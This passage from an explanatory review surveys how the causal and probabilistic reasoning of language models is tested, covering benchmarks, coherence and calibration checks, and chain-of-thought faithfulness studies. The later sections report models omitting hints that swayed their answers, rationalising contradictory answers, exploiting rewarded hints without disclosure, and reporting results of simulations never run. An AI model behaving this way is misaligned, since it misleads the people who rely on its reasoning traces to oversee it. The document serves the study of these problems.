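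CLadder, also from 2023, contains questions about seeing, doing and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how CLadder's developers built 10,000 questions from causal graphs, computed the answers with a causal inference program, and turned the questions into English. All the answers are yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

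Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's generator to produce nearly 10,000 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right, GPT-4 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning 94.7%. But a random forest, a simple statistical method that does not understand language, reached 87% after training on features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it and the presence of certain words. In one category, the right answer was always "no" when the question asked whether one thing affects another and "yes" when the question asked whether one thing does not affect another.

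When Clarke and colleagues then removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, every leading model scored about 50%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

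Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The evidence is strong that CLadder is a poor test, but weaker about what the models do, because a model that is no longer given the graph may guess a plausible one from the story and still answer correctly. It is harder to find another explanation for the CounterBench scores.

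Two other benchmarks from 2026 are closer to what analysts do. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses 174 questions from published studies and textbooks and grades the research design separately from the estimate. GPT-5.3 chose the right general strategy for 81.0% of the questions but specified the whole design correctly for only 37.9%. In 42 of the 108 failures, it left out variables it needed to adjust for. In 24, it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". The grading was strict, since the benchmark accepts only one design per question and 28 designs had the wrong technical name for the effect. Even so, 83.3% of the estimates fell within the reference study's confidence interval, so a plausible estimate was poor evidence of a correct design.

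*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested how well AI agents could use code to analyse newly generated causal models, data and stories. All twelve agents recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in recognising when the graph did not identify the effect and they should decline to estimate it.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded soil property affects both. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. With further assumptions, an instrument can identify the effect on farmers who irrigate because of the subsidy, but the graph alone does not identify the average effect on all farmers. On a set of tasks modelled on real datasets, pass rates for graphs of this kind ranged from 31.0% to 95.2%, with GPT-6 Astra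 scoring highest. Several agents that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

On a harder set, many agents made the opposite mistake with front-door graphs. In these graphs, the treatment works entirely through an intermediate variable that the analyst can measure, so the effect is identifiable despite a hidden confounder. The average pass rate was 40.8%, and agents often failed because they declined to answer.

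### Do models only repeat causal facts?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models cannot reason causally. Text contains many statements of causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, and a model can learn which statements go together without learning anything about interventions. The paper conjectures that this explains models' correct answers to causal questions. In its tests, models of the time were not even good at repeating the facts.

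Good scores on questions with no familiar facts to repeat are weak evidence that a model is making causal inferences. CLadder replaced the nouns in its questions with nonsense words, and scores hardly changed. But Clarke and colleagues have since shown that the phrasing reveals a lot about the answers, so a model could be exploiting it without remembering facts or inferring anything.

CausalDS provides better evidence against the parrot view. Its causal models are new, and results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the story and the variable names but kept the graph. For every task about the effects of interventions, in both sets, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided whether to answer. It is hard to see how a system could do this by repeating facts about irrigation or erosion. Most of the other agents did much worse, so the result does not extend to language models in general.

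Models may be useful even if much of the parrot view is right. Causal assumptions have to come from outside the data, and people also get many of theirs from reading. A model trained on the medical literature may be good at suggesting that frailty belongs in the graph, even if it can't be trusted to derive the adjustment formula.

### Letting a symbolic engine do the derivation

The work could be divided so that the model proposes a graph and a symbolic program handles the do-calculus. DoVerifier, built by He and colleagues, is such a program and checks causal expressions written by models. It applies every permitted rule to the model's expression, then to each result, until it reaches the reference answer or its step limit. If it finds a match, it also gives a derivation that others can check.

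DoVerifier can recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form. On CLadder questions, exact text matching accepted 58% of the expressions from the small model Mistral-7B, GPT-4o acting as a judge accepted 80%, and DoVerifier accepted 94%. In another experiment, a program looked for likely mistakes in a model's expression, such as adjusting for a variable through which the treatment works, and the model then tried again. Accuracy rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues caution that some of this gain may come from giving the model a second attempt.

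The feedback relies on the graph that the model proposed, so it helps little when that graph is wrong. If the model leaves out the arrow from stone size to treatment, the engine will correctly derive from that graph that no adjustment is needed, and the estimate will favour B by 83% to 78%. The reasoning is unsound even though every step is valid. The data would expose this mistake, because without the arrow both treatments should have had the same mix of stones. Instead, 25% of A's patients had small stones, compared with 77% of B's. If the model left out frailty, which nobody recorded, there would be no such figures to compare.

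## How can a probabilistic inference be checked?

A causal inference needs a graph that somebody has to supply. A probabilistic inference needs a **prior**, which is the probability of a claim before the evidence comes in. It also needs **likelihoods**, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them into a **posterior**, the probability of the claim H given the evidence E:

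P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 1% of people have a certain condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 also test positive. Only 90 of the 981 positive results are therefore correct, so the posterior probability of having the condition after a positive result is about 9.2%. Of the 9,019 people who test negative, 10 have the condition, so the posterior after a negative result is about 0.1%.

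Testing people does not change how many of them are ill, so the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the prior of 1%. A positive result has a probability of 9.81% and a negative one 90.19%, and 0.0981 × 9.17% + 0.9019 × 0.11% is about 1%. A common mistake is to confuse the test's detection rate with the posterior and answer 90% after a positive result. The average is then about 8.9%, which exposes the error. But somebody who ignores the test and answers 1% after either result also passes this check, so passing it does not show that an inference is right.

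### Coherence

The averaging rule is one of many rules that probabilities must satisfy together. A set of probabilities is **coherent** if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The classic argument for coherence treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 9% chance of having the condition and an 85% chance of not having it. A bettor can buy both tickets for 94 cents and collect $1 either way. If the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, the bettor could profit by selling the tickets instead.

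A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. If the probabilities are coherent, all the prices come from one distribution, so each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make money in every outcome.

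The guaranteed profit is also a measure of how incoherent a set of probabilities is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define it as the largest value of

min over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢω − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢω is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 81.67% that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone who stakes a third of a dollar on each narrow range and a third of a dollar against the combined range makes 1.1 cents in every outcome.

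Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of share and date, asking each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers ten times as incoherent.

Coherence is harder across separate chats because the model has no access to its other answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on questions about future events, both in separate chats and in a single chat. Across separate chats, the models broke most of the rules in over half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed only one scenario in 30. The models could evidently apply the rules, but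 they did not keep a shared set of beliefs across chats.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested language models' forecasts against ten rules, including the averaging rule, using linked questions built from prediction markets and news articles. A forecaster failed a test if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the averaging rule on 47% of the market-based tests. It failed 58% of the tests of a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

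More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depends on the coherence rule. On the market questions, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error across forecasters, while violations of the averaging rule correlated at only 0.20. Better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey particular rules. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on those rules, but not reliably on others, and they were no more accurate.

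This is a problem for proposals to train models for coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, which can be applied without waiting for the events to happen. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of their tests, including the averaging rule.

### The order of evidence

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of having the condition start at 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds by 10. If the patient also lacks an expected symptom, and this halves the odds, they end at 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. This assumes that the test result and the symptom are independent among sick people and among healthy people.

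Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a reasoner should reach 4.8% whichever finding comes first. If reordering the evidence changes the answer, the reasoner has broken Bayes' rule, unless the order itself is informative. For example, a doctor may have requested the second test only because the first looked worrying.

In 2024 many researchers thought that language models approximated Bayesian inference when they learned from examples in a prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by checking the martingale property, which Bayesian inference requires. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and then invents some more. The invented tosses contain no new evidence about the coin, so the model's later predictions must equal its original prediction on average. If they drift, the model is treating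 its invented tosses as evidence. Drift also shows that the model's predictions depend on the order of the data, because predictions that don't depend on order always have the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve and short patient records. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, but violations were more common with 100. On the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from a prompt was not Bayesian in these models. In 2026, *From Drift to Coherence* reported early drift in a more ordinary setting, where a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

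### Calibration and scoring rules

Coherence can be tested without knowing what happened, but calibration cannot. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, the events it gives that probability happen a share p of the time:

P(event happens | forecast = p) = p

Calibration alone is a weak standard, because if 1% of patients are sick, a forecast of 1% for every patient satisfies it. A **scoring rule** also rewards forecasts that separate the sick from the healthy. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better for both.

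These rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is r and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

This is lowest when p = r. A confident mistake, such as giving 0% to something that happens, receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models learn to predict text by minimising the logarithmic score. Here the score measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether a claim is true.

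The table compares four ways of answering in the medical example.

| Method | After a positive result | After a negative result | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the true prior | 9.2% | 0.1% | Yes | 0.009 |
| Ignoring the test | 1% | 1% | Yes | 0.010 |
| Bayes' rule with a prior of 20% | 71.4% | 2.7% | No | 0.048 |
| Confusing detection rate and posterior | 90% | 0.1% | No | 0.073 |

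The doctor who assumes a prior of 20% is coherent. Her posteriors average back to 20%, and no bettor can build a Dutch book from her probabilities. But of the patients she gives a 71% chance of having the condition, only about 9% have it.

Calibrated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. A forecaster might use Bayes' rule with the true prior when asked whether a patient is sick, but answer 99% for everyone when asked whether the patient is healthy. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but for a patient with a positive result, the two probabilities add up to about 108%.

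Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used methods of estimating a model's confidence systematically violate coherence even when they appear well calibrated. Good calibration does not guarantee sensible decisions either. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models in a simulated prediction market often bet against their own high-confidence predictions, and that better calibrated models were sometimes less consistent.

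### Approximate algorithms

The medical example has two possibilities, sick and healthy. Realistic problems often have too many to add up, so programs approximate the posterior, usually by drawing random samples from it. If nobody can compute the correct posterior, the samples can't be compared with it.

**Simulation-based calibration**, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced, gets round this by inventing problems with known answers. Suppose an algorithm estimates how common the condition is in a town from the test results of 500 people. The check works as follows:

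1. Draw a rate from the prior, say 3%.
2. Simulate 500 test results for a town with that rate.
3. Give the algorithm the results but not the rate, and have it draw 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples are below 3%.
5. Repeat all this many times with new rates.

If the algorithm is correct, the hidden rate and the 99 samples are all random draws from the same posterior given the simulated results, so the number of samples below the hidden rate is equally likely to be any count from 0 to 99. An overconfident algorithm produces samples that are too close together, so the hidden rate too often lies outside them and the counts cluster near 0 and 99. If the estimates are generally too high, the counts cluster near 0.

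The method also relies on the averaging rule. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) explains that the posterior, averaged over all the simulated data, must equal the prior. An algorithm that ignores the data and samples from the prior will therefore pass, just like the doctor who says 1% to everyone. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the method's sensitivity depends on which quantity one ranks. Ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can detect an algorithm that ignores them.

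Running the algorithm so many times takes a lot of computation, and good average performance does not guarantee a good answer for one particular dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method to test whether an algorithm works given the data already observed. The original method simulates all its data from the assumed prior and model, so a correct algorithm passes even if no real town's data resemble the simulated data.

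### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could compute a posterior when they had all the information they needed. They generated fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, using invented names so that models could not rely on memory. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probabilities behind every experiment. The model chose experiments one at a time and updated its probabilities, while a program computed the correct posterior.

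Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. The remaining errors in the reasoning models' traces were mostly numerical slips, which a checker can find by redoing the arithmetic.

In a harder version of the task, the likelihoods had no exact formula, so the posterior required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian program when it could run Python code. Without code, models identified the need for a simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. A reader of the trace could easily mistake these numbers for real results, so a checker needs the execution log.

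These are good results for 2026 models, but with real evidence a model usually has to estimate the likelihoods, and exact calculation does not correct bad estimates. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that models' rough, non-Bayesian updates often led to better performance than exact Bayesian computation. They take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

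Another approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and is then shown which one the traveller wanted. Over five rounds, it should infer how much the traveller cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule to every possible set of preferences chose correctly 81% of the time after five rounds. Eight ordinary models scored between 37% and 58%, and people scored 47%.

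Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 37% to 76%. Training it on the correct choices instead raised its accuracy only to 61%, perhaps because the program's guesses show how much one can conclude from limited evidence. The model trained on the program's recommendations also improved at shopping for real products, from 54% to 73%, without any training on that task.

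In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the Gemma model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. The main objection to this training is that it produces Bayesian behaviour without a derivation, so an inspector cannot trace a recommendation back to a prior and likelihoods.

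### Keeping the inference explicit

A language model can instead write down the assumptions and leave the calculation to other software. One way is to write a **probabilistic program**, which describes how the data could have come about, including the random parts. In simplified code, the medical example looks like this:

```
sick     = flip(0.01)
positive = flip(0.90 if sick else 0.09)
observe(positive)
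return sick
```

`flip(0.01)` is true with a probability of 1%, and `observe` specifies that the test was positive. A simple engine can run the program many times, discard the runs with a negative test, and report how often `sick` is true in the rest, which approaches 9.2%. Anyone can read the assumptions and run the program on a different engine, so they don't have to trust the language model to do the calculation. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues for combining language with probabilistic programs as a broader route to human-like intelligence.

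The engine does not check whether the program describes the world correctly. Suppose the patient tests positive again. If the model adds a second line like the one for `positive`, the odds rise tenfold again and the posterior is about 50%. But if false positives come from a harmless antibody that always triggers the test, and the test always detects the same 90% of cases, the second result adds nothing and the posterior remains 9.2%. The engine will run either program correctly, but the wrong structure does as much damage here as an overlooked confounder does in a causal graph. Data on repeated tests could settle the matter if someone thinks to collect them. With independent errors, only 9% of falsely flagged people would test positive again.

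*LEAP* (2026) divides forecasting in a similar way between a language model and a probabilistic model. The language model first estimates the prior without seeing any evidence, so that the evidence isn't counted in both the prior and the likelihoods. It then estimates the likelihood of each piece of evidence separately, and the probabilistic model calculates the posterior. Readers can therefore trace a forecast back to individual judgments. However, if two news stories repeat the same rumour, multiplying their likelihoods counts the rumour twice unless the system detects the overlap.

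Qiu and colleagues saw how much a wrong assumption can matter when they replaced the simulated travellers with 500 people. The Bayesian program assumed that travellers always choose according to their preferences, but people sometimes did not. Language models trained to imitate the program made better recommendations for these people than the program did. Qiu and colleagues consider explicit systems easier to interpret and possibly more robust, but limited to problems whose structure somebody can write down.

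Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to handle uncertainty about the structure as well. It is a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by weighing the theories' answers:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

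For the patient with two positive results, one theory might be that the test's errors are independent and another that an antibody causes them. If the data, including both results, give these theories probabilities of 60% and 40%, the system should weight each theory's answer by its probability, which gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 9%, or about 34%. Reporting the answer from only one theory would hide the uncertainty about which theory is correct.

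The proposal needs a prior over theories, and Bengio and colleagues favour one that gives simpler theories more weight. No calculation can show that this preference suits the world. The sum also covers only the theories that the system considers, so the system can be confidently wrong if the true explanation is missing. There are far too many theories to sum over exactly, so neural networks would have to approximate both parts. Developers could test the approximation on simulated worlds, but those worlds would come from the same prior.

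## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A probabilistic program gets its answer by running the steps in its text. A language model's answer doesn't necessarily come from the steps in its trace, because the model can also draw on the question and on what it learned in training.

To test whether a model used its written reasoning, researchers cut or corrupt that reasoning, ask pairs of questions whose answers must differ, plant a hint in the question, or erase the content of a reasoning step from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

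### Cutting the trace

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic devised several of the standard tests in 2023. In the early-answering test, researchers cut off the reasoning trace after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after ten, the last nine sentences probably did not produce it. In the filler-token test, researchers replace the whole trace with dots.

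Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. In one medical case, a man has a kidney injury and a net-like rash on his feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. In the trace, the model lists these findings, adds a high count of one type of white blood cell, and concludes that cholesterol has blocked small blood vessels. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time.

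If deleting any one step of a model's reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, the model may still have used every step, though Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. Suppose a model considers five findings and chooses a diagnosis if at least three support it. If all five do, deleting any one leaves four, and the diagnosis doesn't change. A model can also redo a deleted step. Without the line "144 ÷ 3 = 48", it can still divide the 144 in the line above by three.

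Other results from the same study fit this reading. Basu and Chakraborty created film reviews with either one cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a reasoning step changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time for single-cue reviews and 35% of the time for conflicting ones. One piece of evidence matters more when the evidence is balanced, so a low percentage may be due to the question as much as the model.

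Basu and Chakraborty also found that Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its reasoning. Yet deleting a step changed only 1.4% of its answers. They call this scaffolding and conclude that the specific steps are arbitrary. The written reasoning as a whole was clearly needed, but the model may have recomputed each missing step from the others.

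At the other extreme, deleting a step changed 88.3% of o4-mini's verdicts on film reviews. This figure may overstate how much the verdicts depended on the steps, because it may include cases where the model gave no usable verdict. Such failures were probably common in a companion test, where o4-mini saw only one of its steps and repeated its original verdict 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time.

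### Corrupting a step

A model can fill in a missing step automatically, but it can either follow or reject a wrong one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. They did not ask for the answer in a separate message, because the model could then have started again from the question. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google.

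| Questions | Right answers before any change | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a planted error led it to a wrong answer. But the kind of error also varied, since Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into the word problems and misleading sentences into the other questions. Further tests showed that difficulty and the kind of error each matter. On word problems, misleading sentences caused a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases. On hard multi-step arithmetic, wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases and misleading sentences in at most 24.2%.

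If a model gives the same answer after researchers plant an error in its written reasoning, it may have corrected the error openly or recovered silently, without mentioning it. Only a silent recovery suggests that the answer came from something other than the written reasoning, and silent recoveries are hard to count. When Jia and Mu had a language model separate them from open ones, the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions.

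Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, made the outcome easier to classify by using a puzzle in which every correct step is known. A model has to track the letters A to D through a series of swaps between four boxes. Suppose the boxes hold BACD after the first swap, and the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. The correct result is BADC. Xin replaces BACD in the written reasoning with another possible arrangement, such as CABD, and lets the model continue. If it then writes CADB, it is working from the altered text.

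The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit through to the final answer 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the largest, with 14 billion. Small models often failed because they could not track the boxes at all, but the trend held among the more capable models even when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own earlier steps had been right. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases.

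The models needed the written steps. With four or more swaps, their direct answers were no better than picking one of the 24 possible arrangements at random. This is good evidence that a trace produces the answer when a model cannot do the task any other way. Changing the letters also changed the answer predictably, which would not have happened if the steps in Xin's puzzle had only given the network more room to compute. Earlier work showed that extra tokens can help in that way, since models can learn to solve some otherwise impossible problems by writing meaningless dots first.

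Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend: larger models depended less on their written reasoning in many ordinary tasks. The two results are compatible, because a larger model can do more of an ordinary task without writing out steps. Even in Xin's puzzle, among the Qwen3 models that had been through the full training process, accuracy on two swaps without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. Xin tested no model with more than 14 billion weights, so a much larger one might manage four swaps without written steps.

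### Contradictory answers

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model would rarely write an edited reasoning trace itself, so its answer may change because the text is odd and not because the edited step mattered.

Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this by asking ordinary questions in pairs. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. But it also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. In one of those traces, its stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either trace might seem plausible on its own, but no single standard supports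 both answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models 4,834 such pairs of questions, ten times each. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and made its errors in that direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

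The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a different release date for a film when the film is mentioned first, its trace may accurately report the date it used. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but think rationalisation is more likely. The models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one question and changed them for the other, and measurements taken inside the network before the reasoning began partly predicted the bias.

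The low rates for reasoning models do not mean that nearly all their traces are faithful, because a model would also pass if it recalled the right answer to both questions and generated a made-up argument for each.

### Planted hints

In April 2025, Anthropic published the best-known results on whether models acknowledge what influenced them. The test works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
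2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model used the hint.
4. Check whether the trace mentions it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a hint marked fish as the correct option, so the model wrote a long argument that fish increases the risk of cancer.

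Anthropic expected that a model would disclose its use of hints more often if it relied more on its trace. Training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic acknowledges that these questions did not require a trace, and a hint makes the trace even less necessary by supplying an answer. The low rates are therefore compatible with Xin's finding that models follow their steps when they need them.

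*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint and was as low as 35.5% for one type.

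Some of the variation comes from the measurement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was somebody's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and omit many things. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than one who can read the reasoning.

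### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace may omit the hint and still describe steps the model used. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, and then applied other tests to the same traces.

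In many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases, and the highest rate was 60%. Zaman and Srivastava also used a method that Tutek and colleagues developed in 2025, which erases a reasoning step from the model's weights. For example, to erase the step "The Ajay River is in India", researchers train the model until it is unlikely to produce this statement, while trying to leave its other behaviour unchanged. They then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the model presumably relied on the information in that step.

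For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces that Zaman and Srivastava could test this way contained such a step. The test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and a whole trace passes if one step succeeds. The test can show that the model relied on a piece of information, but not that it relied on the sentence it wrote.

Another experiment separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it is given the original question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the model is instead given the original question with a trace it wrote when the hint was present, the probability is 35%, so the indirect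 effect is 25 points.

Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects using traces that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The trace was therefore helping to produce the answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. It could still mislead a reader, because it did not reveal that the hint had biased its argument towards one option.

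Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model can often mention the hint if it gets more attempts. With 16 attempts per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. This is weaker evidence because a user normally sees only one trace. A model that mentions a hint in one trace out of ten has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. Extra attempts hardly increased mentions of two less conspicuous kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the measure can distinguish real unfaithfulness from incompleteness, but the same pattern would appear if the model mentioned those hints in close to zero percent of traces.

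Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

Because the tests disagree, researchers have begun to evaluate the tests themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), also by Zaman and Srivastava, does this by editing a fact in a model's weights. They then know which of two explanations fits what the model now relies on, and a good test should rate that one higher. They found shortcomings in the existing tests and recommend methods, such as paraphrasing the trace, that avoid unnatural text. Their comparison depends on the edit having worked, which they could check only indirectly.

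### Are traces explanations?

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a trace is not an explanation. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor important in producing the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it, though it may omit unimportant computation. Evidence from inside networks suggests that models often follow several routes to an answer in parallel, while a trace usually describes only one. Barez and colleagues therefore want further evidence before anyone treats a trace as an account of how the model reasoned.

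Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without showing that it produced the answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%).

Defenders of traces reply that when a task is hard enough, the written steps are all or a large part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and want researchers to show it for each task. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful.

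The remaining dispute depends largely on what a reader needs to know. If the question is whether one written step depends on another, such as whether the 96 in the bulb trace came from the 48, corrupting the 48 can provide evidence. But a reader who wants to know whether a professor's opinion swayed the answer needs a trace that leaves out no important influence. No test described here can establish that a trace is that complete, because a hint test covers only the hints that researchers thought to plant.

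### Training answers to depend on the trace

Developers could also try to make the trace produce the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a trace faithful if the question affects the answer only through the trace. With Z for the question, X for the trace and Y for the answer, this means:

p(Y | Z, X) = p(Y | X)

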